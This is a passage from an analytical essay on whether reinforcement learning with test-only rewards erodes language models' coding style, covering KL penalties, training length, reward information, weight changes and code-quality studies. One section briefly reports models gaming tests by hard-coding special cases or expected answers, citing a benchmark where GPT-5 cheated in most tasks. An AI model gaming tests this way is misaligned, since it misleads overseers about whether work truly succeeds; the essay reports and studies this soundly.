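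Shenfeld and colleagues did not study this kind of training. In *Retaining by Doing*, generating new answers once per pass was enough to prevent most forgetting, which suggests that training on moderately old answers does little harm to other abilities. Older answers can cause other problems, however. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), allowing a longer delay between generating answers and training on them slowed early learning. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), PPO's clipping can handle small delays, but after a large one it may hold the model near an outdated, weaker policy. Mode-seeking training may be especially sensitive to delay, as it was in *AsyncOPD* (2026), where models were trained to imitate a teacher.

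Training on an old sample threatens a model's style less than training on another model's output, because the old sample comes from an earlier version of the same model, whose habits are probably closer to the starting ones. The system's rules for handling delays could matter more. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* warns that discarding answers that take too long can favor short ones. In coding, such a rule would discourage bloated functions, but also useful documentation and thorough debugging.

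### Long runs and rare solutions

On-policy sampling keeps each update close to the current model rather than the original one, like a KL penalty whose reference model is replaced after every step. The language models in *RL's Razor* went through their training data only once, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know how the results extend to the largest models.

Lai and colleagues' results on a longer sequence of tasks give some reason for concern. Average accuracy on the seven tasks was almost the same without a KL penalty as with one (59.5% against 60.0%), but without it, training became unstable on the last three tasks, and the researchers had to restart it from earlier versions of the model. They also tested whether the model describes objects that aren't in a picture. When the model reasoned before answering, its score fell from 86.6 to 74.2 after training without the penalty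 and rose to 88.5 after training with it.

The details of the reward also affect how far an on-policy run moves from its starting model. *CodeGrep* (2026) trained an agent to find relevant files for a coding model. With one way of scaling the reward, the agent's divergence from the reference model reached about 0.31 by step 900, compared with about 0.09 with another.

Problems that the starting model almost never solves allow the largest changes, because even the closest successful policy is far away. If the model passes once in a thousand attempts, that policy is 6.9 nats away. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that, in controlled tasks, reinforcement learning combined simple steps from pretraining into strategies that the starting model did not have. A coding model that learns something this new may have no established style to preserve for that kind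 of program. The style it develops may depend largely on the style of the first few programs that happened to work.

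## Is reinforcement training too short to change coding habits?

Reinforcement learning might end before a model's coding style changes much, even if neither a penalty nor on-policy sampling preserves that style. Pretraining exposes a model to trillions of tokens of text and code. Reinforcement learning usually lasts a few thousand updates, and under the usual reward each program earns only a pass or a fail. Coding habits learned from so much pretraining data should therefore survive.

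This argument conflates the number of updates, the compute they use, the information in the rewards and the change in the model's behavior. Drift is a change in behavior, and the other three predict it poorly.

### Counting updates

Published runs range from 200 steps (Together AI) to 10,400 (R1-Zero). Zheng and colleagues' experiments on fast and slow code ran for 4,000 to 8,000 steps, toward the upper end of that range.

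They carried out both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on their 7B model, so the two stages can be compared. Fine-tuning on example solutions took 24,829 steps, and reinforcement learning then took 6,000. The learning rate, which scales how far each step moves the weights, was about 61 times lower in reinforcement learning. Multiplying the steps by the learning rate gives a crude measure of how far the weights could move, and by that measure fine-tuning was about 250 times larger. Yet reinforcement learning was still enough to make the models run out of time more or less often, depending on which tests counted.

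The amount of training in a step also varies, since one step may use a few dozen programs or several thousand. The step count for a final run can also leave out earlier rounds. Zheng and colleagues analyze the last 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning for their tool-using model. Before those, they ran 4,000 steps, fine-tuned the original model on the successful attempts, ran another 8,000 steps, and fine-tuned the original model again on the results. The model that began the final run had therefore inherited habits from 12,000 earlier steps, although those steps hadn't updated its own weights.

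### Shares of compute

Reinforcement learning made up only a small fraction of the training cost of OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). By contrast, Cursor's coding model Composer 1.5 used more compute for training after pretraining than for pretraining its base model, according to Digital Applied, a marketing company that writes about AI products. Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement, adds that Cursor scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further than before on the same pretrained model. Both accounts are secondhand, so the comparison with pretraining is less certain than Cursor's own published figures.

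Cursor's *Composer* reports that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 went into "additional training and RL". The total includes the training of Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, the open models Cursor built on, so Cursor's own training used between five and six times as much compute as theirs. But Cursor's training included further pretraining on code, so reinforcement learning accounted for at most 85% of the total.

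Much of the compute in reinforcement learning also goes into writing programs rather than learning from them. Zheng and colleagues assigned equal numbers of processors to the two jobs. The effect of the same compute can vary greatly with the algorithm. Epoch AI describes one method whose scores rose more than twice as steeply with compute as GRPO's.

Developers still have reason to keep increasing reinforcement learning's share of the training budget. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied how to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. They used chess because trying many splits with full-size language models would cost too much. They pretrained small models on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, and ran GRPO on chess puzzles for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. A model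 earned a reward of 1 only if every move in its solution was right.

When a model with 20 million parameters had one attempt to solve a puzzle, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. When the models had 16 attempts, more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

The chess runs were long enough to change the model's individual choices considerably. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it could raise the probability of correct moves that the model had almost never chosen, though it also reinforced some wrong moves.

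Shen, Li and colleagues also found that models with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning, and a billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. They measured success rather than style, so the results don't prove that heavily pretrained models change their habits faster. But they also don't support the idea that long pretraining makes a model resist later training.

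### Information in a pass or a fail

Toby Ord explains in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that a reinforcement learning run can use a great deal of compute and still receive very little information. In pretraining, each token provides about 16 bits at first, because the model is picking from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, and still provides about 3 bits once the model can guess much of the text. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most 1 bit, and the model may have to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning to get it, or a million in a long software task. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning offers between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pretraining does.

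The reward provides a full bit of information only when the model passes half the time. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a pass rate of 10% and to 0.08 bits at 1%.

Ord points out that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that rewards for partial success can provide more than 1 bit. The value of the information also varies. It is almost always useful to know whether a solution worked, but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

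This last point matters most for coding style. When a model can already write both clean and messy code, the rewards only have to show which style passes more often, and that takes few programs. If programs pass about half the time, 200 in each style are enough to make a ten-point gap in pass rates twice as large as its standard error. Reaching that ratio with a one-point gap takes 20,000 in each style. A trainer who samples 512 programs per step, split evenly between the styles, would collect that many in about 80 steps.

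On long tasks, the final reward gives less information about any single habit. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes attempts that span hundreds of thousands of tokens, in which one failed tool call among hundreds has a minimal effect on the final reward. A redundant check or a poor variable name would usually matter even less. Such a habit therefore probably changes the pass rate very little in either direction, and training needs more attempts to distinguish that effect from noise.

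Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same task twice, which also favors general habits. The model could benefit only from learning that carried over to other tasks, such as a coding style.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning succeeds, despite providing so little information, because it teaches narrow skills in great depth, without the broad gains of pretraining. If so, it may have little effect on a coding model's knowledge of history or its prose style, but it is much more likely to change the model's code, because code is what the model practices.

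### How many steps a change of habit needs

If a model can choose its style but not which programs will pass, each training step shifts the log-odds of a style in proportion to its pass-rate advantage. The size of the shift also depends on the model, the learning rate and the algorithm. Suppose, for illustration, that a step would shift the log-odds by 0.1 if one style always passed and the other always failed. A style with a one-percentage-point advantage would then gain 0.001 per step, so its log-odds would take 5,000 steps to rise by 5, compared with 500 steps for a ten-point advantage.

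A gain of 5 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 148. It would raise the share of programs with messy code from 40% to 99%, or from 1% to 60%. The switch to unsafe database queries in Yao and colleagues' 7B model was a similar shift, of 4.8.

At the illustrative rate, a model that starts with 40% messy code would change as follows:

| Pass-rate advantage of messy code | Steps to raise its log-odds by 5 | Messy share after 200 steps | Messy share after 8,000 steps |
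|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 50,000 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 point | 5,000 | 45% | almost 100% |
| 10 points | 500 | 83% | almost 100% |

A short run therefore protects code quality when messy code has only a small advantage, but this protection disappears as developers train for longer. If a 200-step run raises the share of messy code only from 40% to 45%, few experiments would detect the change, yet a run 20 times as long at the same rate would raise it to 97%. Finding no drift after a few hundred steps is therefore weak evidence that a run of several thousand would show none.

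The results in the table depend on the advantage lasting, but it may shrink as the model learns to solve its training problems. Developers can restore the advantage by adding harder problems, as Cursor did during the Composer 2.5 run once the model was solving most of its tasks.

### A habit that changed within 15 steps

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues tracked how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python while solving mathematics problems, a habit it has even though it cannot run the code. Before training, it wrote Python in 65% of its answers to a set of 500 test problems. The researchers then trained it with rewards for correct answers and with several poor substitutes, such as rewarding wrong answers, any answer in the right format, or answers at random. Under every reward except the random one, the share of answers with Python rose to about 90% in the first 15 steps. Random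 rewards had a similar effect more slowly.

They also rewarded the habit directly, by giving a positive reward to any answer that contained the word "python", even if the answer was wrong. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of answers contained the word.

The reward in this last experiment depended entirely on the habit, so the result allows a rough check on the illustrative rate. The log-odds rose by at least 4 in 20 steps, or 0.2 per step, twice the rate in the table. At that speed, a style with a one-point advantage would need about 2,500 steps to gain 5 in log-odds. This rate is probably somewhat high, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation enlarges such updates. Habits such as naming variables or handling errors may also change more slowly, because they recur throughout a program, while writing Python in a mathematics answer is a single conspicuous choice.

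Under correct rewards, Python became more common at first, then gradually less common as the model improved at reasoning in words. After 150 steps, it appeared in 237 of the 500 answers, compared with 325 before training. Someone who measured the habit only at step 15 would have concluded that training favored it and missed the later decline.

Two other models began with the same habit even more firmly established. Qwen2.5-7B used Python in 92% of its answers and OLMo2-7B-SFT in 98%, but both were more often right without it:

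| Model | Answers with Python before training | Accuracy with Python | Accuracy without Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 61% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 40% | 62% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21% | 40% |

Correct rewards steered both of these models away from Python. So a habit that is nearly universal after pretraining and fine-tuning can still decline quickly if an alternative works much better. But models that never wrote Python before training didn't start, which fits the idea that a few bits of reward can select an existing habit more easily than create a new one.

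When Shao and colleagues removed clipping from the algorithm, random rewards no longer produced the same rise in Python use over 650 steps, and the performance of runs with different random seeds rose or fell unpredictably. This suggests that several hundred steps are enough for a model's performance to change noticeably by chance, without any useful reward, although it doesn't show how much its coding style would change.

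Researchers disagree about why the model's scores on mathematics rose. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's earlier training data, makes such results unreliable. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training activates memorized shortcuts. Either explanation would make the gain in accuracy less impressive, but neither changes how many answers contained Python. A more serious limit is that the effect varies between models. In the revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues emphasize that rewards unrelated to correctness often failed to help Llama3 and OLMo2.

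### Does reinforcement learning leave most weights alone?

Another reason to expect habits to survive is that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were the same. In R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged even after more than 8,000 steps.

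The changed weights were spread across nearly every part of the network. In two further experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but let only those weights change. The resulting models were almost identical to the ones trained without this restriction and did at least as well on every reported test. The researchers suggest that so few weights changed mainly because the model was trained on outputs close to what it would already write. They found that KL penalties had little effect on the number of changed weights.

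Much of this apparent stability comes from rounding. The models stored their weights in bfloat16, a compact number format. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a weight in this format changes only if the update is more than roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At the learning rate Zheng and colleagues used, a typical step moves a weight by at most about 0.00000014, so about 560 steps in the same direction could pass before the stored value changed.

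Trainers often keep a second copy of the weights in float32, a more precise format in which these small updates add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the two copies of a 30B model in five reinforcement learning setups. Between one transfer of weights and the next, less than 1% of the bfloat16 weights changed, but more than 99.4% of the float32 weights did. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training entirely in float32. The models performed just as well and no longer had a large group of unchanged weights.

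The two kinds of training still differ after accounting for rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a measure designed for bfloat16 and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning does seem to move weights less, as its low learning rates would suggest.

If a trainer keeps no high-precision copy of the weights, small updates are permanently lost. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, cites work in which 77% to 98% of the bfloat16 weights in small language models never changed during fine-tuning. Such losses might slow a drift in coding style, but they can also prevent learning. The same paper cites a robot model that scored 10 after training entirely in bfloat16 and 90 after training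 with higher precision.

How much the weights change is a poor guide to how much behavior changes. In Shenfeld and colleagues' digit task, different measures of the size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, far less than the KL divergence did. The percentage of unchanged weights can also be misleading, because even a small share of a large model is many weights. Training changed 14% of R1-Zero's 671 billion weights, or about 94 billion, which was enough to make it reason at far greater length than the model it started from.

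## Is clean code more likely to pass tests?

By the covariance rule, a test-only reward favors clean code if clean programs pass more often than messy ones on the same problem. This would protect quality better than a KL penalty or a short training run, because it could improve a model's style as well as slow its decline. There are good reasons to expect that clean programs pass more often and good reasons to expect that they don't, and most published correlations don't compare programs written for the same problem.

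### How clean code could prevent mistakes

A language model writes a program one token at a time, and each new token depends on the text before it. When the model uses a variable thirty lines after naming it, a name like `shortest_route` still describes what the variable holds, but with a name like `d2` the model has to infer this again from the surrounding code.

Small functions can also reduce the chance of a mistake. Suppose a program needs the same calculation in three places, the model gets it wrong 2% of the time, and mistakes are independent. If the model writes the calculation out three times, the chance of at least one mistake is 5.9%. If it writes one function and calls it three times, getting each call wrong 0.5% of the time, the chance is about 3.5%. But if it gets calls wrong as often as the calculation itself, the chance rises to 7.8%, and the repetitive version is safer.

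### Experiments on names and structure

Most experiments on naming change the code a model reads and test how well the model understands or continues it. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) found that anonymous names lowered accuracy and confusing names lowered it most, including when models completed unfinished code. The effects were small when a model could work out the answer without the name.

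In *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025), models wrote whole programs after seeing example solutions, which is closer to the situation in training. Meaningful names in the examples helped the models pass tests, and misleading names made them less likely to pass. Very long names, of about three words each, may have distracted the models, so the names that best help code pass tests may not be the most descriptive ones.

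Names seem to matter less in the short puzzles that trainers often use. *When Names Disappear* (2025) compared models' summaries of code before and after its informative names were removed. For code organized into classes, where names had a median length of about 8 characters, the summaries often got worse, describing the code line by line instead of stating its purpose. For solutions from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming contest problems, the summaries hardly changed. Names in those solutions had a median length of about 2 characters, so removing them took away little information.

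Models can also infer what a variable does from how the code uses it. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) tested whether a variable's role, such as stepping through a list, could be read from a model's internal activity. It scored this with AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Replacing the variable names with neutral ones lowered the score by at most 0.017, to between 0.878 and 0.887. The score for a comparison method that used only the names fell from 0.602 to 0.492, which is about chance.

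These results suggest that a test-only reward would favor descriptive names mainly in longer programs, where it is hard to tell from nearby lines what a value means. Even in those programs, a model that reasons before writing code may have already explained each value in its reasoning, which would make the names less useful as reminders.

The evidence on structure is weaker. *FunPRM* (2026) prompts a model to divide its solution into small documented functions, and a second model scores each function as a step in the reasoning. Using these scores to choose which of several programs to submit led to more passing submissions than other selection methods did. But the method changes both how programs are structured and how they are selected, so its success doesn't show that small functions made the programs more reliable.

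Asking directly for better code has a less predictable effect on correctness. *RobuNFR* (2025) found that adding quality requirements to a prompt reduced code smells, which are signs of poor design, by about 35% on average and improved readability by about 24%. But pass rates varied more with the wording of the prompt. The standard deviation of pass rates was at most 1.16 with no quality requirement, but reached 5.47 in one case with requirements about code design.

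### Why messy code might pass more often

Adding redundant checks is a low-risk way to guard against failing tests. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of code generation, reports that models often fail to handle edge cases, such as unusual inputs. A model that can't identify which edge cases matter can check for all of them. If an extra check fixes 3% of programs and breaks 1%, it raises the pass rate by two percentage points. This benefit shrinks as the model learns which checks a problem needs, but the redundant ones may remain.

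Special cases can also help a flawed program pass tests, by giving it a separate branch for each input that its general method gets wrong, or even the expected answers to particular tests. Kadam cites a benchmark built to detect this kind of cheating, on which GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks.

A single long function also has advantages. The model doesn't have to track the argument order and return type of each helper function, and every variable is available wherever the code needs it. Dividing the program into functions allows new mistakes, as in the example with three calls. In a 20-line contest solution, the division may prevent fewer errors than it introduces.

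### Correlations within and across problems

Because GRPO compares programs only within a problem, a study that mixes problems can even point in the wrong direction, finding that clean code passes more often when training would favor messy code. Suppose a model writes 100 programs for an easy problem and 100 for a hard one:

| Problem | Clean programs that pass | Messy programs that pass |
|---|---|---|
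| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 2 of 20 (10%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Both together | 74 of 100 (74%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |

Messy programs pass more often than clean ones on both the easy problem and the hard one. Clean programs pass more than twice as often overall, but this is misleading because most of them are solutions to the easy problem. If we keep only the passing programs, the clean share falls from 80% to 79% on the easy problem and from 20% to 11% on the hard one.

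The covariance of quality q and reward r separates these two effects:

Cov(q, r) = E[Cov(q, r | problem)] + Cov(E[q | problem], E[r | problem]).

The first term on the right is the average covariance within a problem. The second measures whether problems with cleaner code also have higher pass rates. If q is 1 for clean code and r is 1 for a pass, the example gives 0.0975 = −0.012 + 0.1095. GRPO subtracts each group's average reward, which removes the 0.1095 and leaves only the −0.012 to affect the model's style.

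A pattern across models may not predict what happens when one model learns to pass more tests. *PROBE* found that models with higher pass rates also wrote code that was closer in wording and structure to reference solutions. But when the models received feedback on their programs, their code became more correct without becoming clearly closer to the reference solutions.

### 65,663 programs on LiveCodeBench

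*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud et al., 2026), the largest relevant study, analyzed 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench. SonarQube, a code analysis tool, found fewer maintainability issues in the programs that passed. Those programs also had a better maintainability index, a score that combines a program's length with measures of its complexity. These results seem to support the view that clean code passes more often.

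But passing programs were also longer on average, and models with higher pass rates generally wrote longer and more complex code. Passing and failing programs had about the same number of functions, so there is no sign that dividing code into small functions helps on these problems.

Problem difficulty could easily explain why passing programs have fewer maintainability issues. Programs by OpenAI's o3 that passed averaged 0.69 issues on easy problems and 2.12 on hard ones. All of o3's programs for hard problems, including those that failed, averaged 2.18. Difficulty made a far larger difference than passing did. Since models pass easy problems more often, passing programs would have fewer issues overall even if clean code were no more likely to pass on any given problem.

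Huang and colleagues also published averages for the most accurate model from each of ten organizations, separated by difficulty. These averages allow a fairer comparison, because they hold the model fixed and partly control for difficulty. Here are the figures for six of the models on hard problems:

| Model | Lines of code, all programs | Lines of code, passing programs | Issues, all programs | Issues, passing programs |
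|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 30.2 | 27.3 | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.8 | 42.1 | 2.34 | 1.85 |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.9 | 41.1 | 2.65 | 2.38 |
| o3 | 36.6 | 35.9 | 2.18 | 2.12 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 49.7 | 46.7 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Mistral-Large | 25.7 | 32.3 | 1.84 | 2.77 |

Passing programs were shorter than the average program for eight of the ten models on hard problems and for all ten on medium problems. Across all 73 models the pattern reversed, probably because stronger models write longer programs and also pass more often. Mistral-Large is an exception in the table, but its averages for passing programs are less stable because weaker models pass few hard problems.

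These comparisons are somewhat encouraging for code quality, but they still combine results from different problems. The easier of the hard problems probably need less code and produce more passes. Passing programs may therefore be shorter because of which problems the model solved rather than how it wrote the solutions.

The result also depends on whether faults are counted in total or per line. Among passing programs by Qwen3-235B, the number of faults found by the style checker Pylint rose from 5.19 on easy problems to 13.87 on hard ones, but the number per 100 lines fell from 45.68 to 33.78. Longer programs contain more faults in total, even when they have fewer per line.

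When Huang and colleagues repeated the analysis on HumanEval with 29 of the models, correctness and cleanliness were more closely linked. Models with higher pass rates tended to write code with a better maintainability index and fewer maintainability issues, and were less likely to write much longer code. HumanEval's problems are simpler, so a correct solution may not need the extra branches and steps that a hard contest problem does.

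LiveCodeBench includes ten programs by each model for each problem, but Huang and colleagues used only the first. They therefore did not compare a model's passing and failing programs for the same problem.

### Two other studies that mix problems

Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad (2026), in *Benchmarking the Titans*, found almost no relationship between correctness and quality. They had GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 3 each attempt 85 HumanEval problems in C#. Across the 340 programs, the correlation between the share of tests passed and a combined quality score was 0.075.

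The data can't support such a strong conclusion. If we treat the programs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.075 runs from about −0.03 to 0.18. Only 16 programs failed any test, and a correlation is necessarily small when one outcome is so rare. If we count each program as a pass or a fail, a correlation of 0.075 corresponds to a quality gap of about 0.36 standard deviations. With equal numbers of passes and failures, the same gap would give a correlation of about 0.17.

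The quality score also includes correctness as one of its five equally weighted parts, which biases the correlation upward. This affects another of the study's findings, that GPT-4's quality score was 17.1 points lower on failed tasks than on successful ones. GPT-4's six failing programs passed about 49% of their tests on average, so the correctness part alone would account for about 10 points of that gap.

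Ghalandarian and colleagues found that when two models solved the same problems, the complexity of their programs correlated at 0.63 to 0.69. Much of a program's complexity therefore comes from its task, so they recommend comparing complexity only within a task or adjusting for the task's usual level.

*Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025) used 53 complexity metrics to predict which programs would pass. Some metrics correlated clearly with passing, especially on HumanEval. But this result has the same weakness, because metrics such as the number of loops in a program partly indicate how hard the programming problem is.

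The paper's own example shows how a metric can be related to failure without causing it. The task is to return the even digits between two numbers. GPT-4o's failing program returns all the even numbers in the range, while the correct program checks whether each number is 2, 4, 6 or 8. The failing program is almost twice as complex by Halstead effort, a measure based on the operators and values in the code (94.89 against 48.60). But it is shorter and arguably just as easy to read. It fails because it solves the wrong problem, and cleaner code would not have fixed that.

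When a model's code failed, Sepidband and colleagues also told the model which metrics to change. On HumanEval, this raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's pass rate by 35.71%, compared with 12.5% for repeated feedback without the metrics. But the prompt asked for different values, not lower ones, so the gain may have come from trying a new approach rather than from simplifying the code.

### Thirteen current models

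Kadam's results seem the most encouraging for code quality. Across thirteen models current in October 2026, those with higher pass rates on recent programming contests had fewer maintainability issues per thousand lines (r = −0.96), and a language model rated their code as more readable and maintainable (r = 0.90). The pattern was similar on large software projects. Models that completed more tasks on the DeepSWE benchmark also scored higher on FrontierCode (r = 0.91), and their code deteriorated less when they repeatedly extended it (r = −0.97).

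But these are finished models, and developers usually train them on more than tests. Developers with more resources can buy more computing power for training on tests, and can also pay people to judge code or add rewards for good style. The stronger models would then write cleaner code even if the test reward alone had made it worse.

Results on code speed are weak evidence that capability doesn't automatically improve every quality. The contest pass rate correlated at only 0.22 and 0.15 with two measures of efficiency. This fits with developers having worked harder on maintainability than on speed, but it could also mean that some skills improve together and others don't.

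Kadam's results do count against one simple prediction, that the models best at passing tests will write the least maintainable code.

### Comparisons on the same problems

No published study seems to have measured whether one model's cleaner programs pass tests more often than its messier programs for the same problem, though two studies come close.

Ashrafi (2026), in *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini solve all 164 HumanEval problems using six methods. The simplest was a single request for code. The others added some combination of an analyst that plans the solution, a tester that reviews the code without running it, and a debugger that runs the code and repairs it. Every role used the same model, so the six methods differed only in process.

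The six processes formed two groups. One group's code was 50% to 130% more complex than the other's, but it didn't pass more often. The difference in complexity remained when Ashrafi looked only at passing programs. These results count against the idea that longer and more complicated code is generally safer. But the processes differ in other ways that affect correctness, and HumanEval's problems are short. The metrics also measure only size and complexity, not whether the extra code consists of useful checks or clutter.

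Kadam's experiments come closer to selection among a model's own samples. In one, a model wrote four programs for each problem. The method discarded programs that failed the public examples and chose the one with the fewest weighted findings from automatic checkers. Kadam then ran hidden tests on the chosen programs. The contests took place after the models' training data ended, and the maintainability figures come from separate tasks:

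| Model | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines, single program → cleanest of four | Contest pass rate, single program → cleanest of four |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 → 15.3 | 69.8% → 68.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 → 21.8 | 21.9% → 25.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 → 19.2 | 27.7% → 29.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 → 20.7 | 23.0% → 24.1% |

The code became clearly cleaner, but the changes in pass rate were all smaller than their uncertainty of about 6 points. Discarding programs that fail the public examples should also raise the pass rate somewhat, whether or not the choice among the remaining programs favors clean code. If clean programs were far more likely to pass than other programs for the same problem, the pass rates should have risen more. The results don't rule out an advantage of a few points for either style.

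On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests, both Gemma models solved fewer problems correctly as they wrote more candidates. The cleanest program that passed the public examples was apparently not the most likely to be correct. Kadam attributes this to the checkers being an imperfect guide to correctness.

In another experiment, the models revised their programs to remove the issues the checkers had found, keeping a revision only if it passed the public examples. This cut maintainability issues per thousand lines by 61% to 64% but didn't measurably change contest pass rates. On HumanEval+, three models' pass rates fell by 5 to 10 points. Kadam suspects these losses are specific to HumanEval+, which the models may have seen in training and where two of them had little room to improve.

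Cleaning up a finished program is a weak test of whether good names and structure help a model write correct code, because the model has already made most of its mistakes by then. Kadam's experiments suggest that cleanliness, as the checkers measure it, has little effect on passing in either direction. Yao and colleagues' results with type annotations support the same conclusion.

### Measuring the missing correlation

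Researchers could directly measure whether clean code is more likely to pass tests by having the starting model write many programs for each of a large set of problems, with the same prompt and sampling settings. They would test every program thoroughly and score its maintainability in several ways. For each program, they would subtract the problem's average maintainability score from the program's score and the problem's average pass rate from its test result, multiply the two differences, and then average the products. This gives the covariance within problems, which predicts how training will first affect style.

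The problems should include many that the model solves only some of the time. Researchers should also repeat the measurement during training, because a style's advantage can shrink as the model improves.

This correlation can lead training to favor clean code even if clean code doesn't cause programs to pass. A model may write a clean, correct program when it understands the problem, but add branch after branch to a failing one when it misreads it. Cleaning up the failing programs wouldn't make them pass, but training would still reinforce the clean style of the successful ones. To test whether style itself affects success, researchers could randomly assign good or bad names, or different structures, to the start of each program and let the model write the rest.

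Much of the data needed to measure the correlation may already exist. If LiveCodeBench has all ten programs for each pair of model and problem that Huang and colleagues studied, there are more than 650,000 programs to compare. If a fifth of those pairs include both passes and failures, and the programs in each of these pairs are split evenly between two styles, the standard error of the average gap in pass rates between the styles would be about 0.3 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a one-point advantage.

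Most of those programs, however, come from models that had finished training. Trainers who use GRPO already test groups of programs, so they would only need to add static analysis to track the correlation during reinforcement learning.

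## Does debugging its own code teach a model to write legibly?

When a program fails its tests, the model can still succeed by finding and fixing the mistake. Single-attempt pass rates don't count these repairs, so they may underrate clean code. The same bug should be easier to find in a short, well-named function than in one full of redundant checks.

In reply to the 2025 argument with the two search functions, one programmer guessed that models write cluttered code because they never have to maintain it during training. He or she expected code to become very clean once models had to work on their own code over long periods. After that, models might favor whatever design patterns suit many AI agents working on the same program. Another respondent predicted that code would improve sooner, because language models could already review code well enough for trainers to use their reviews as a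 reward.

A reward based on reviews would no longer be test-only. Under the maintenance prediction, by contrast, tests alone could favor good code if the tasks were long enough. This requires four things. The reward has to depend on how well the model later works with its own code. Legible code has to make that later work more successful. The training algorithm has to give the early choice of style some credit for the later success. And code that is easy for the model to work with has to be easy for people too.

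### How repair can reverse an advantage

Suppose clean first attempts pass 40% of the time and messy ones 45%. If the model has only one attempt, a test-only reward favors the messy style.

Suppose the model can now see the failed tests and try once more, and that it repairs 50% of failed clean programs and 30% of failed messy ones. Clean code then succeeds in 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 70% of cases, and messy code in 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 61.5%. Clean code now leads by 8.5 points, although the tests are the same.

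Clean code could do better than messy code with a much smaller repair advantage. The two would do equally well if the model repaired about 36% of failed clean programs and 30% of failed messy ones.

The size of the lead also depends on how many repairs the trainer allows. If each repair has the same chance of success as the one before, the figures are:

| Repairs allowed | Clean code succeeds | Messy code succeeds | Lead of clean code, in points |
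|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 45% | −5 |
| 1 | 70% | 61.5% | +8.5 |
| 2 | 85% | 73% | +12 |
| 5 | 98% | 91% | +7 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 98.4% | +1.5 |

With enough repair attempts, the model fixes nearly everything and style hardly affects the reward. Repair also matters less on easy problems. Suppose clean first attempts pass 90% of the time and messy ones 95%. If one round of repair fixes the same shares of failures as before, 50% for clean code and 30% for messy code, messy code still passes more often, at 96.5% compared with 95% for clean code.

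All of this depends on the model working from the failed program. If it discards that program and writes a new one in the same style, the second attempt is as likely to pass as the first was. Clean code then succeeds within two attempts 64% of the time and messy code about 70%, so messy code still passes more often.

### From prompting to training

Early work on debugging changed only the prompt. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023) gave models a few demonstrations of how to run a program, explain it in plain language and use the explanation to find the mistake. This improved accuracy by up to 12% on tasks with unit tests, and by 2% to 3% on database queries that had no unit tests. But prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't change how the model writes by default.

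*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng et al., 2024) used reinforcement learning to teach Llama models to debug. The model had up to three attempts at a programming contest problem. After a failed attempt, it received the results of public tests, along with any error messages. It received a reward of +1 if its final program passed every test, including private tests it was never shown, and −1 otherwise.

Before training, the 70B model hardly benefited from this feedback. It solved 27.4% of the test problems in three attempts with feedback and 26.2% in three independent attempts. After training, it solved 40.1% with feedback and 30.3% without. The reward in this setup does depend on how well the model can use its own failed code.

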